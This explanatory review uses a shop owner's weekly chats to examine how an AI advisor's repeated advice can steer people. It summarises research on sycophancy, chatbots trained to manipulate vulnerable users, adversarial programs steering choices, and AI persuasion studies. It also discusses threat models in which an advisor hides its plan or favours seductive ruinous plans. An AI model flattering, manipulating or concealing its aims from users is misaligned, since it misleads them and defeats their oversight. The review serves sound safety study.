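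They tested this in 2024 with a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and users played by other language models. In one setting, users talked to the chatbot about problems such as a temptation to use drugs. Only 2% were "gameable", meaning that they would reward the chatbot for encouraging them. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from the information it had about their character and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

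Another of their settings is more like the shop. The user asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking, then acted, and gave feedback after seeing how it went. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and far more users went ahead. The researchers had arranged for the harmful choice to feel good at first, which they admit is unrealistic. These conversations lasted only one or two turns. Training over as many as ten turns didn't significantly increase the harm, but the researchers attribute this to unstable training, so we can't tell from the experiment whether more turns are more dangerous.

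The experiment involved no real people and used models that are now old, so it mainly shows that this can happen. Later research has focused on *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users and flatter them. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews the dispute over its origin. In one widely used set of human preference data, agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, which suggests that sycophancy comes from training on feedback. But one team also found it in models that had not yet had such training, though this result didn't hold for OpenAI's models of that type. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) and *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) also address this question.

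The last possibility is that the advisor is wrong about loans, perhaps because it underestimates what they cost small shops, and so makes the same mistake every Friday. As with the honey orders, identical mistakes add up much faster than random ones, and ten answers that lean the same way can look like a deliberate effort to persuade.

The advisor's mistakes can even seem to adapt to the owner when it agrees with her opinions. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* reports that stating an opinion reliably makes models more agreeable, while claiming expertise hardly matters. If the owner writes "I think the leaflets worked", the advisor may agree and recommend more leaflets. She takes this as confirmation and sounds surer the following Friday. Her belief in leaflets then grows every week without either of them learning anything new about them.

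She could get some idea of the cause by opening new chats and entering the same figures with different attitudes to borrowing. An advisor that is wrong about loans would tend to recommend one every time. One with a habit of pleasing her would recommend it only when she sounds keen. An advisor with an aim would keep recommending the loan but change its approach to suit each attitude. The causes can be mixed, though, and an advisor with an aim might behave well if it suspected a test.

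Asking the advisor for its reasons is less useful. When Williams and colleagues had their trained models write out reasoning before answering, that reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

### What good teachers and doctors do

A good doctor adjusts everything the advisor can adjust. She learns that one patient wants the statistics and another wants to hear how treatment went for somebody like him. She decides which symptoms to ask about. When a cure is no longer possible, she helps the patient aim for less pain instead. She reminds somebody halfway through treatment how little of it is left. A music teacher may even wait until a pupil can nearly play a piece before telling him it is difficult, which is Ely and Szydlowski's scheme used for something the pupil wants.

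So adaptation alone isn't a sign of manipulation, and an advisor that gave everyone the same speech would be worse. Good intentions matter, but Morris's advisor has them and still slants her advice. It also matters whether the adaptation helps people judge the advice or only makes them more likely to take it.

In the shop model, suppose again that three quarters of the advisor's steps close the gap and the rest are exactly backwards. If the advisor finds the presentation that pleases the owner, she accepts 80% of all its steps, good and bad, and typically misses by £320 after ten weeks. If it finds the explanation that she understands best, she may accept 80% of the good steps but only 20% of the bad ones, because she can see what is wrong with them. She then typically misses by about £150. She might not notice the difference on any one Friday, since either way she gets a reason that suits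 her.

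## How far do adaptive exchanges move people in experiments?

The example of the two kinds of owner used invented figures for how much an advisor gains by learning from replies. To measure the real effect, an experiment has to compare an exchange that responds to the person with one that doesn't, and keep everything else the same. This is difficult because a responsive program usually also says more and takes more of the person's time.

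### Rewards that depend on the last choice

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built programs that steer people without saying anything to them. They first trained a neural network on records of people playing a simple game, so it could predict a player's next choice. They then trained a second program, the "adversary", against this network and used it on real people.

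In the first game, 157 people recruited online repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen and earned a cent for every smiley face. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. It had to put exactly 25 rewards on each square, so neither was better overall, but people still picked the adversary's target square 70% of the time. Simulations suggest that it rewarded the target square when the player was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards on turns when the player was unlikely to notice them.

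The tactics relied on a good model of the player. Against a standard learning algorithm, the adversary trained on human data got the algorithm to pick the target only 55% of the time, compared with 73% for an adversary trained on that algorithm.

The 70% doesn't show how much the adversary gained by responding, because the researchers compared it with the 50% that equal rewards might suggest, and a schedule of rewards fixed in advance might also have beaten 50%. An open-loop adversary did have an effect in their second game, where players had to press a key at most signals and hold back at a few rare ones. The adversary set when the rare signals came without any information about how the player was doing. The 139 players made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the rare signals came at random. But the two games are too different to compare the gains.

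The third game is the most like the shop. In each of ten rounds, a human investor receives 20 units of money and passes any part of it to a trustee. The experimenter triples that part, and the trustee decides how much to give back. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings played the trustee against 209 people, and it earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. It gave back a lot in the early rounds, then much less, and nothing in the last. The hostile adviser in Sobel's theory behaves the same way, but nobody had programmed the adversary to do so. The same method can also serve a fair aim, since a second adversary, trained to make the two players' earnings equal, narrowed the gap between them.

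These adversaries set the payoffs themselves, which the shop's advisor can't do because it doesn't decide what customers buy. The players also knew only what the screen showed them and were playing for cents. The researchers measured choices only during the games, so we don't know whether any of the bias lasted.

### A conversation or a single message

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) compared conversations with single messages more directly in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Across three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, before and after a language model tried to persuade them. Most people had a conversation with the model, but some read a 200-word persuasive message instead.

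With GPT-4o, the message moved people by about 7 points and the conversation by about 10, a difference of 2.9 points. With GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points. A single message therefore had about 70% of the effect of a conversation. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. That range describes the conversation's total effect, not its advantage over the message.

The advantage of about three points has several possible causes besides the model's ability to respond. One is personal data. The researchers tested this separately by giving some models the person's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also details such as age and party. This added only 0.43 points. But the models could already learn about people from their replies, so the test measures the effect of adding personal data to a conversation and gives little evidence of how much the replies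 themselves contribute.

The conversations may also have persuaded more because they contained more information. They averaged nine minutes and seven exchanges, which left room for many more factual claims than a 200-word message. Across persuasion strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points of extra persuasion. At that rate, the conversations would have needed about ten more claims than the message to explain the difference for GPT-4o, and twelve more for GPT-4.5, but the average conversation in the whole project contained only 5.6 claims. This suggests that information doesn't explain the whole difference, though the calculation is rough because some models made far more claims than average and the 0.30 is a correlation.

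Two other results give mixed evidence on adaptation. When the researchers instructed models to draw out people's views before arguing (deep canvassing), the models were less persuasive than when simply told to be as persuasive as possible. The researchers also trained a scoring model to predict, from the conversation so far, which of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's mind most. Always sending the top-scoring reply made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive. It also added about one claim per conversation, but at 0.30 points per claim, that explains little of the gain. Even so, the scoring model may have picked replies that would have worked on anyone, rather than replies suited to the particular person.

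A cleaner test would be to send some people replies the model had written for someone else. They would get the same number of words and claims over the same number of minutes, but the replies would not be adapted to them. For the shop, this would mean sending one owner the ten Friday messages meant for another.

### Slowing the AI down

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses.

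The researchers then limited the AI to messages of about 55 words, sent after about a minute and a half, to match the debaters. Its effect fell by 4.2 points, to the level of debaters who had since had eight hours of coaching. The number of exchanges hardly changed (6.4 against 6.5), so the limited AI had about as many chances to respond, but its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. This is good evidence that much of the AI's advantage over people comes from how much it can say.

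The limited AI still moved people by nearly 10 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic. Some of that shift may have come from the AI responding to what people said, but any decent argument has some effect, and the study had no single-message condition to separate the two.

People were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how much people felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

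In the last of the four experiments, participants got a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. Some talked to Claude Opus 4.6, and others to one of 18 professional canvassers whose firm had raised money for that charity for years. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more and those who talked to the AI gave about 21p more. Because every group had a conversation, the experiment shows that an AI can persuade people to give a little money in ten minutes, but not that it did so by adapting to them.

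In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. After five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and by then neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

### Changing minds and getting people to act

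Studies of opinions don't show what gets people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured action in experiments with 14,779 UK adults, some of whom talked to an AI that urged them to sign a real petition with their name and email address. These conversations lasted seven minutes on average. Compared with a neutral chat, they raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

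The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The researchers found no significant correlation between the two effects across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, or across eight persuasion strategies. With so few data points, they could have missed a real correlation, especially as all eight strategies raised signing by similar amounts (16 to 24 points). But giving lots of facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst of the eight for getting signatures, which also suggests that the two effects work differently.

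The most successful strategy let the model choose and combine tactics as the conversation went on. It raised signing by 23.7 points, compared with 21.2 for the best single tactic, which was to help people plan when and how they would act. The extra 2.5 points could come from adapting to the person, or just from using more tactics.

The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. If the same holds in the shop, an advisor that favours borrowing would be more likely to get a half-willing owner to sign for the loan than to persuade one who hates debt.

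Choices between products can also shift a lot. In one condition of *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61% of people chose a sponsored book, compared with the 20% expected if they had picked at random.

### Do more turns bring more influence?

In the 2025 and June 2026 studies of opinions, people could leave after two exchanges. Those who stayed longer may have been easier to persuade from the start, so we would learn little about the effect of additional exchanges by comparing short conversations with long ones. Assigning the number of exchanges at random would solve this problem. The experiments described here don't do that, but some track people's opinions during the conversation.

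*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much people agreed with a statement after each message from GPT-5, usually over four exchanges. About half of them barely changed their views. The rest moved a lot early on, then went part of the way back and settled. However, the analysis sorted only 84 people into two groups, and the method would have produced two groups from almost any data. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), acceptance in the control condition likewise rose early in a five-turn dialogue and then levelled off.

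So a fourth or fifth message seems to add less than the second. This may not apply to the owner's fourth or fifth Friday, because by then she has acted on the earlier advice and has new results to discuss. In a part of the study by Moore and colleagues that is closer to her situation, 106 people described a real decision they were facing, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one, and GPT-5 argued against the way they were leaning. This changed their beliefs significantly more than a control conversation did, but the study didn't measure what they went on to do.

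*Talk2AI* (2026) used a more realistic timetable: 770 Italian adults each discussed one topic (climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation) with a language model in four waves over four weeks. Its data can be used to track beliefs over repeated conversations, although the model wasn't advising people on what to do next. In *Tailored to you*, people saw a chatbot as more competent and felt closer to it over successive sessions. They also volunteered more about themselves, which would give an advisor more to adapt to, but the study can't establish whether feeling closer made them more open.

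### A careful reasoner and an agreeable chatbot

Small effects could still add up over many exchanges, as when the advisor kept agreeing with the owner about her leaflets. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models this using an example about vaccines, which works just as well for leaflets.

Suppose leaflets don't bring in customers, and the owner starts out 50% sure that they do. In each round she states an opinion, and the more confident she is in a view, the more likely she is to state it. The chatbot then mentions one of two new facts about leaflets, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while an agreeable one picks a fact that supports what she just said, or makes one up if neither does.

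She assumes the chatbot is impartial and updates her beliefs by the rules of probability. Every message in favour of leaflets multiplies her odds that they work by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and every message against divides those odds by 1.5. To become 99% sure that leaflets work, she needs 12 more messages in favour than against.

An agreeable chatbot can mislead her even if it never makes anything up. Let p be her confidence that leaflets work. If she says they do, the chatbot can find a supporting fact unless both facts point to the truth, so it succeeds 64% of the time. If she says they don't, it supports leaflets only when both facts are misleading, which happens 16% of the time. So

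chance that the next message favours leaflets = 0.64p + 0.16(1 − p) = 0.16 + 0.48p

At p = 0.5, the next message has a 40% chance of favouring leaflets, the same as with an impartial chatbot, and most owners will drift towards the truth. But once p passes about 0.71, that chance exceeds 50%. Three more misleading messages than accurate ones raise an owner's belief in the false view from 50% to 77%, and from there it tends to reinforce itself. With these numbers, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of it is under 1% with an impartial chatbot and about 15% with a truthful one that always agrees when it can.

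The user does the arithmetic correctly in every round, but she treats the messages as a random sample of the facts when the chatbot picked them to match her opinion. In effect, she counts her own opinion as new evidence each time the chatbot sends her a matching message.

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that makes up claims at random, regardless of what the user thinks, which removes the feedback loop but keeps the falsehoods. In 10,000 simulated conversations at each setting, users who trusted the chatbot became 99% sure of the false view significantly more often when its made-up claims agreed with them than when the claims were random. Within the model, then, responding to the person adds influence beyond that of the false claims themselves.

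In the model, the serious danger is to users who think the chatbot is impartial. A user who knows it may be flattering her does much better, because she can estimate how often it flatters and discount what it tells her. Her risk is still higher than with an impartial chatbot at some levels of flattery, but it can't be large. If she starts at 50% and knows how common each level of flattery is, probability theory limits her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the false view to about 1%, averaged over those levels.

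The shop owner has some protection that the model leaves out, because she can count the vouchers customers bring in, and the chatbot can't select that evidence. One such fact a week might not be enough, though. If it is as reliable as the chatbot's facts, an owner who is already more than about 92% sure that leaflets work will still, on average, become surer. Two a week would lower her confidence, however sure she was. If she gets only one message each Friday, she can't become 99% sure in ten weeks, since that takes at least 12. The simulations ran for 100 rounds, which is closer to chatting every evening.

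### From one conversation to ten Fridays

Most of these studies measure an opinion, or one small action, after a single conversation of about ten minutes, but the shop owner acts on advice for ten weeks. The studies show that a short exchange with an AI can change what people do straight afterwards, at least when the action is small. Conversations also changed opinions more than short messages did, though it's unclear from these studies how much of the difference comes from responding to the person.

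Multiplying these effects by ten would overstate the effect of ten weekly conversations. Suppose each Friday's conversation moves the owner 10 points towards some view, and 40% of that effect remains after a month. If the effects add up and fade at a steady rate, she will have moved about 46 points right after the tenth conversation. If the later conversations only restore what has faded, she will have moved 10. The experiments are consistent with either figure. The advisor will also usually recommend a different step each week, so the conversations may not all move her towards the same view.

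The size of the effects may not carry over either. In most of the experiments, the AI was told to persuade, so the results measure what it can do when it tries, and an ordinary advisor may not be trying. The participants were mostly paid volunteers discussing an assigned subject. The owner asked for advice, which probably makes her easier to influence, but she also has more at stake than a £1 bonus.

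Even though the effects fade, they can last long enough to matter to her. If the advisor talks her into the loan in week seven, she only has to stay convinced until she signs. She may no longer want the loan by the following summer, but she will still be repaying it.

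## Can the person tell where the steps are leading?

If the owner had known in week one that the advice would lead to a bank loan, she could have thought about the loan before anyone started persuading her. She can find out where she is heading by reading the plan before she starts or by watching the results as they come in. A fixed plan lets her read ahead, while next-step consultation mostly lets her watch the results. A contingency plan lets her do both, if she can read through all its branches.

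Correcting her takings each Friday makes them easier to predict but makes the steps harder to predict, so being at the till every day may not be enough for her to tell where the steps are leading. In the shop model where gaps stay the same size, full correction brings her takings much closer to target than a fixed plan does, but she knows the steps in advance only under the fixed plan. Under full correction, each step cancels the previous week's shock, so over ten weeks the steps absorb nine shocks, and their combined effect is typically £300 in one direction or the other.

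Suppose she has to borrow £1,000 for extra stock to raise weekly takings by £100, and repays £1,000 whenever the advisor tells her to lower them by £100. After ten weeks her debt will typically have moved by £3,000, and even an honest advisor couldn't have told her in week one whether it would go up or down. She sees takings close to target every Friday while the uncertainty about her debt grows.

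### Would she stop in time?

The hopeful view is that people carrying out a harmful plan will notice what they are doing. In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong imagines a plan that consists of killing people one after another. An AI agent could start on it at once. A tool would need people to carry out the plan, and even if the tool disguised it, they would become suspicious after the first two deaths and stop. The plan would fail, so a tool that searches for effective plans wouldn't propose it.

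Selling off the shop's fittings would raise takings for a few weeks, but an owner who is told to sell the fridge one Friday and the shelves the next will probably object before selling the counter.

Armstrong also argues that reading a plan in advance may not help much. The most effective plan for a large goal would probably be a long list of ordinary-looking actions, such as funding a laboratory, emailing a politician or typing a series of commands. Readers couldn't tell what the actions would achieve together, so they would depend on the AI's summary. If the AI scores its summaries by whether people will later agree with them, it can score well by changing what people agree with. People can't pick the best of several summaries either, because they don't understand the plan being summarised. Armstrong says they could practise on small problems, but he doubts that this would guarantee accurate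 summaries of very large plans.

The owner can easily read a ten-line plan. If the plan were long enough to set every order and price for ten weeks, she would probably read only the summary, and she might learn more from the honey piling up in the back room than from the plan.

But Armstrong doesn't think that people's ability to stop makes a tool safe. If people abandon any plan that alarms them, the plans that succeed are the ones they never want to stop, or want to stop only when it is too late. A search for effective plans will therefore favour seductive ones.

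Suppose an advisor can choose among 200 plans that would all raise takings. Half would leave the shop healthy, and half would ruin it in a way that takings don't reveal until later. The owner would stop 90 of the 100 ruinous plans in time. If the advisor foresees this and drops those 90, only 10 of the remaining 110 plans are ruinous, so the chance that a randomly chosen plan is ruinous falls from one in two to one in eleven. A commenter on Armstrong's post similarly suggested that an AI that allows for people's reactions might propose more reasonable plans, because people won't accept monstrous ones.

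But an advisor that searches for the highest takings doesn't pick at random. Suppose the ruinous plans bring in slightly more because they use up credit and goodwill that the healthy plans preserve. The top-ranked plan is then one of the ten remaining ruinous plans, so the owner still ends up with a ruinous plan even though her vigilance eliminated 90% of them.

Armstrong was writing about a superintelligent AI, which could predict people's reactions very well. A current chatbot will more often misjudge when a particular owner would stop, and each mistake gives her a chance to catch a bad plan.

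Even if she sees where she is heading, stopping may no longer make sense. The 13 owners in the food-guide example learned the truth in week four and carried on, because by then finishing was worth more to them than giving up.

### Five per cent a week

An owner who checks her figures every Friday can also miss a slow change. Suppose she starts with £10,000 of debt, and each week's advice leads her to borrow more for stock, so her debt grows by 5% a week. Her rule is to stop and think if it grows by more than 8% in a week, so these increases never trigger it.

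| End of week | Borrowing | Rise on the previous week | Rise on the starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £10,500 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | £11,025 | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | £12,763 | 5% | 28% |
| 10 | £16,289 | 5% | 63% |

Her rule never makes her stop, although she owes 63% more after ten weeks. If she had applied the same 8% limit to the rise since the start, she would have stopped in week two.

The weekly rule could miss a much larger rise than this. If borrowing rises by just under 8% every week, it more than doubles in ten weeks without exceeding the weekly limit. Comparing borrowing with its starting level catches any total rise of more than 8% at the next Friday check, however slowly it built up. At 1% a week, the total rise passes 8% in week eight.

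Asking what to do next naturally leads to the weaker comparison. She reports how this week went, usually compared with last week, and the advisor works out a step from where the shop is now. If she opens a new chat each Friday and pastes in only the last two weeks' figures, the advisor can't compare them with the start either.

The stronger comparison will also stop an owner who is sensibly borrowing for Christmas stock. She might then decide that the new level is fine and measure from there. With borrowing rising by 5% a week, she would have to make that decision five times in ten weeks. She could still talk herself into accepting each new level, but she would at least have noticed the rise.

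A fixed plan that lists the borrowing for each week shows her the £16,289 before she borrows anything. If the plan gives only the rule "let borrowing rise by 5% a week", she may add up ten increases of 5% and expect to owe £15,000.

### Small steps and standards

We can't tell from the arithmetic which comparison people actually make. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009), a well-known paper, seemed to show that they judge each step against the one before. Gino and Bazerman showed 76 people a series of photographs of a jar containing about $10 in pennies, each with an estimate of the amount. To approve an estimate, participants signed a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the truth. They earned 4% of each estimate they approved, so higher estimates paid more. But one time in ten, the computer checked the estimate and fined them $5 if they had approved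 it and it was too far off.

Half of the participants saw accurate estimates for ten rounds before they jumped to about $14. For the others, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached the same level. In the last six rounds, when both groups saw identical estimates, the gradual-rise group approved 52% of them, compared with 24% in the other group.

In a second study, 74 people approved or rejected estimates for 12 rounds and then made their own, earning money if they were accurate. Those who had seen the gradual rise guessed $11.14 on average, and those who had seen the jump guessed $10.23. The small steps seemed to have changed the first group's idea of what $10 in pennies looks like.

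These results are no longer good evidence that people overlook gradual change, although people may still do so. Many Co-Authors is a website where Gino's co-authors record who handled the data in their joint papers. In February 2025, Bazerman wrote there that he had taken part in a direct replication of one of the studies. It did not confirm the original result, and he no longer stands by the paper's claims. The site also records that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and that Bazerman never had access to the raw data.

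Other research covers people's own misconduct, which is closer to the owner's case because she carries out the steps herself. *The slippery slope*, by Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues, found that people may justify a series of gradually increasing misdeeds to themselves. In their four experiments, getting away with minor infractions made it easier for people to justify more serious ones, according to the Association for Psychological Science in *The Slippery-Slope Effect*. Justifying each step is a different problem from failing to notice the change. An owner who pays her supplier three days late, then a week late, then a month late may know exactly how late she is and have an excuse ready each time, so comparing her conduct with the starting point would help her less than it helps with the borrowing.

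Small steps also feature in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s. An experimenter told each participant to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time through 30 switches, from 15 volts to 450. The shocks were fake, but the participants didn't know that, and in the first published experiment 26 of 40 men went to 450 volts. The psychologist Steven Gilbert argued in 1981 that the even steps helped to cause this. Somebody who has just given a shock of 195 volts will find it hard to explain why 210 is unacceptable, so there is no obvious point at which to refuse.

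Milgram didn't compare small steps with large ones, so his experiment doesn't show how much the small steps mattered. An experimenter also stood by and told the men to continue, which the shop's advisor can't do in the same way. But all 14 men who refused to go on did so after the 300-volt shock or a later one, and the victim first pounded on the wall at 300 volts. This suggests that people are more likely to stop when something noticeably changes. A sudden drop in takings might make the owner stop, but another 5% of borrowing probably wouldn't.

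### Arriving without knowing the way

A driver following directions on a phone gets one instruction at a time, like the owner, and usually arrives. In 2008, Ishikawa and colleagues tested what people learn about a route on the way by comparing a GPS device with a paper map and with direct experience of the route. People using the device did worse than those using the map. According to the British Psychological Society's summary, the researchers suggested that people may have been unfamiliar with the technology, and that constant updates may have kept them looking at the screen instead of their surroundings. Another possible reason was that the small screen couldn't always show both their position and the destination. A long chat has a similar drawback, because on the tenth Friday the latest step is on the screen and the starting point is nine weeks further up.

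*Relationships between Methods for Presenting Information on Navigation Tools* compares tools that require different amounts of planning. People who followed a route shown on a device were worse at recognising scenes from the trip than people with a paper map that showed no route. Having to plan the route themselves may have mattered more for the map users than using paper instead of a screen. If so, the owner wouldn't necessarily learn more from a fixed plan than from Friday advice, because someone else does the planning in both cases. She could still look up week ten in the fixed plan, though.

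In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) looked for a longer-lasting effect. They estimated how many hours 50 regular drivers in Montreal had used GPS in their lives, then had them find objects without GPS in virtual mazes surrounded by landmarks. Drivers with more hours of GPS use drew slightly worse maps of one of the mazes afterwards (a correlation of −0.22) and noticed fewer landmarks (−0.26). These correlations account for about 5% and 7% of the differences between people. Thirteen of the drivers came back about three years later. Those who had used GPS more since the first test showed a larger decline in map drawing (−0.52, with a 95% interval from −0.79 to −0.21).

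The paper attributes the decline to GPS use, partly because heavy users didn't rate their sense of direction as worse, which suggests that they weren't compensating for a weakness. But these self-ratings are a poor guide to ability. They had no significant relationship with performance in the maze that people drew, and in the other maze, people who rated themselves more highly did worse on some of the tests. A driver might use GPS more because of a poor spatial memory without knowing that it is poor. The paper also reports 55 correlations between GPS habits and performance, of which it counts 16 as significant, and the follow-up group was tiny. *How is GPS used?* describes two explanations that researchers have proposed for such links, one of which is that people who depend on GPS don't exercise their own navigation skills.

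The immediate effect is better supported than the lasting one, since several studies found that people learn less about a route when a device guides them along it. That is often acceptable if they get where they want to go. But a driver has chosen her destination and will notice if she ends up in the wrong town. The owner has set a target only for her shop's revenue, so she could reach it and then find that the rest of the shop has changed in ways she didn't choose.

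### Being told what to do or what is wrong

*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) compared two decision aids for pilots. Each of 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches on which they encountered icing. Nine had a *status display*, which described the icing problem, nine had a *command display*, which told them what to do about it, and nine had no aid. The researchers varied whether the information was accurate and how familiar the icing conditions were.

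Both status and command displays helped pilots when the information was accurate. When it was wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially with command displays and in unfamiliar conditions. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

A shop owner who asks an AI "what should I do next?" is asking for a command, such as "close on Mondays". The AI could instead report the shop's status, for example that weekday mornings have lost a fifth of their customers while Saturdays have stayed steady. She may be able to tell if the report is wrong, because she has stood behind the counter all week. If it is right, she learns something about where the shop is going.

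The groups were small, and pilots have to respond much faster than the owner, who has a week between reports to question an instruction if she thinks of it. But wrong commands did the pilots the most harm in unfamiliar conditions, and a shop losing customers for unknown reasons is also an unfamiliar situation.

### What people's chats with Claude show

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence from ordinary AI use. It analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, language models read the conversations instead of the researchers. One model filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and another rated the rest on a scale of none, mild, moderate or severe. The researchers then studied summaries of groups of similar conversations.

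They were looking for *disempowerment*, which they define as a person's beliefs becoming inaccurate, or the person's value judgements or actions no longer fitting their own values. A transcript rarely shows a person's values, so they mostly rated the potential for disempowerment. "Action distortion potential", for example, means that a person has largely handed over decisions that involve their values. Asking for advice doesn't count as disempowerment in itself, and neither does losing a skill. Their example is someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS.

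Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. A severe potential for distorted actions appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those about software development. The researchers also found signs that beliefs had actually been distorted in 0.048% of conversations, and that actions had been distorted in 0.018%, or about 270 of the 1.5 million.

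Some of these conversations closely resemble the owner's Fridays. One summary describes exchanges of 15 to more than 200 turns on topics like business planning, medical treatment and financial decisions. The users asked what to do, accepted detailed plans as authoritative and often came back for the next instructions. The rating scale lists a pattern of asking "what should I do" under moderate action distortion potential, so the owner might well be counted in the figures.

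In the conversations with moderate or severe action distortion potential, people most often brought one decision after another without handing over increasingly consequential ones, although a substantial number of conversations did escalate. Distorted beliefs were more likely to build up, as users sought confirmation, got it and added to their theory. Most people who showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief kept expressing belief in it rather than regret.

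In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got more approval than average. So did conversations with signs that people had actually adopted false beliefs, while those with signs of distorted actions got less. One of the main signs of a distorted action was that the person said they regretted it, so the method mostly finds distorted actions that people had already noticed. The ratings therefore don't show that people notice bad actions more easily than bad beliefs.

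The main limitation for the owner is that Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately. If she regretted her loan the following summer and never mentioned it in the same chat, the study would not have counted it. They say their figures for actual harm are probably too low for reasons like this. The ratings are also rough. On a test set, more than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". The data cover only Claude, and two of the four authors worked at Anthropic.

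A long conversation with an AI can lead a person astray even if he keeps asking where it is going. In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Canada, asked ChatGPT about the number pi. Over three weeks and about 300 hours, he came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics with dangerous implications for computer security, and with ChatGPT's encouragement he tried to warn the authorities. According to The New York Times, he asked the chatbot for a reality check more than 50 times, and it kept reassuring him. He began to let go of this belief when he described the discovery to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which answered that it was almost certainly not real.

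Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later published an analysis of the conversations. His automatic tests on a sample of 200 of ChatGPT's messages classed more than 85% as showing unwavering agreement with Brooks. The case became famous because it went so badly, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens. But the owner will see from her sales if the leaflets fail, while Brooks had few visible results to watch and learned most of what he knew about his theory from the system that had helped him build it.

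### When reading ahead matters most

Watching works well for a step that the owner can undo and whose effects show quickly, such as a price change. But a loan makes the following weeks look better because the money arrives before the repayments, so she needs to read about it before she signs, even if she takes the rest of her advice one week at a time.

It also matters how fast things change relative to how often she looks. If borrowing rose by 5% on each of six trading days instead of once a week, it would be up by 34% before the first Friday report, and even comparing it with the starting level would be too late to prevent that. Slower changes leave her more time, provided she remembers where she started.

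She may also miss where the steps are leading if she sees only one at a time. Suppose a fixed plan tells her to cut her best assistant's hours in weeks two, four and six. She can read all three steps together and guess that the assistant will leave. If she gets the same steps on three separate Fridays, each may look like a small saving, and her takings may show no sign of trouble until the assistant hands in her notice. Reading ahead is more useful here because she can use what she knows about people before there are any results. It won't help her foresee a surprise such as roadworks, though.

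Finally, she can read ahead only if the advisor has a plan it can disclose. An advisor that replans every Friday has a draft of the remaining weeks, and although the draft will change, she could ask whether it currently includes a loan. A chatbot that answers each question separately may have no draft. If she asks it in week three where its advice is leading, it can write a forecast on the spot, but its later answers may not follow it. Her borrowing could rise by 63% without the advisor or anyone else aiming for that, and she would then learn more by comparing her borrowing with its starting level than by asking about the plan.

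If the advisor wants to hide where it is leading her, it will leave the destination out of any plan she asks for, and reading that plan may falsely reassure her. Watching results may not help either, because the hostile advisor in Sobel's theory can be accurate for six weeks and lie in the seventh. The first bad result she sees may be the loan itself. A written plan would still give her something to compare the advice with. If it contained no loan, she would know in week seven that the advisor had departed from the plan, and she could ask why before signing.

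## Which safeguards keep the error correction and limit the influence?

The owner can ask for both a plan she can read in week one and advice that adjusts to her results. She can also limit the information the advisor has about her or what it is allowed to answer. These safeguards differ in how much error correction they keep, how much adaptive influence they remove, and whether they show her where the steps are leading.

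### A plan that the advisor revises every Friday

Suppose the advisor writes a plan for all ten weeks on the first Friday. The plan states where the shop should end up, what results to expect on the way, and which results should make the owner stop. On later Fridays the advisor may change anything in the plan, but it has to list every change and give a reason. Three of the Fridays might look like this:

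| Friday | What the owner reports | What the advisor writes |
|---|---|---|
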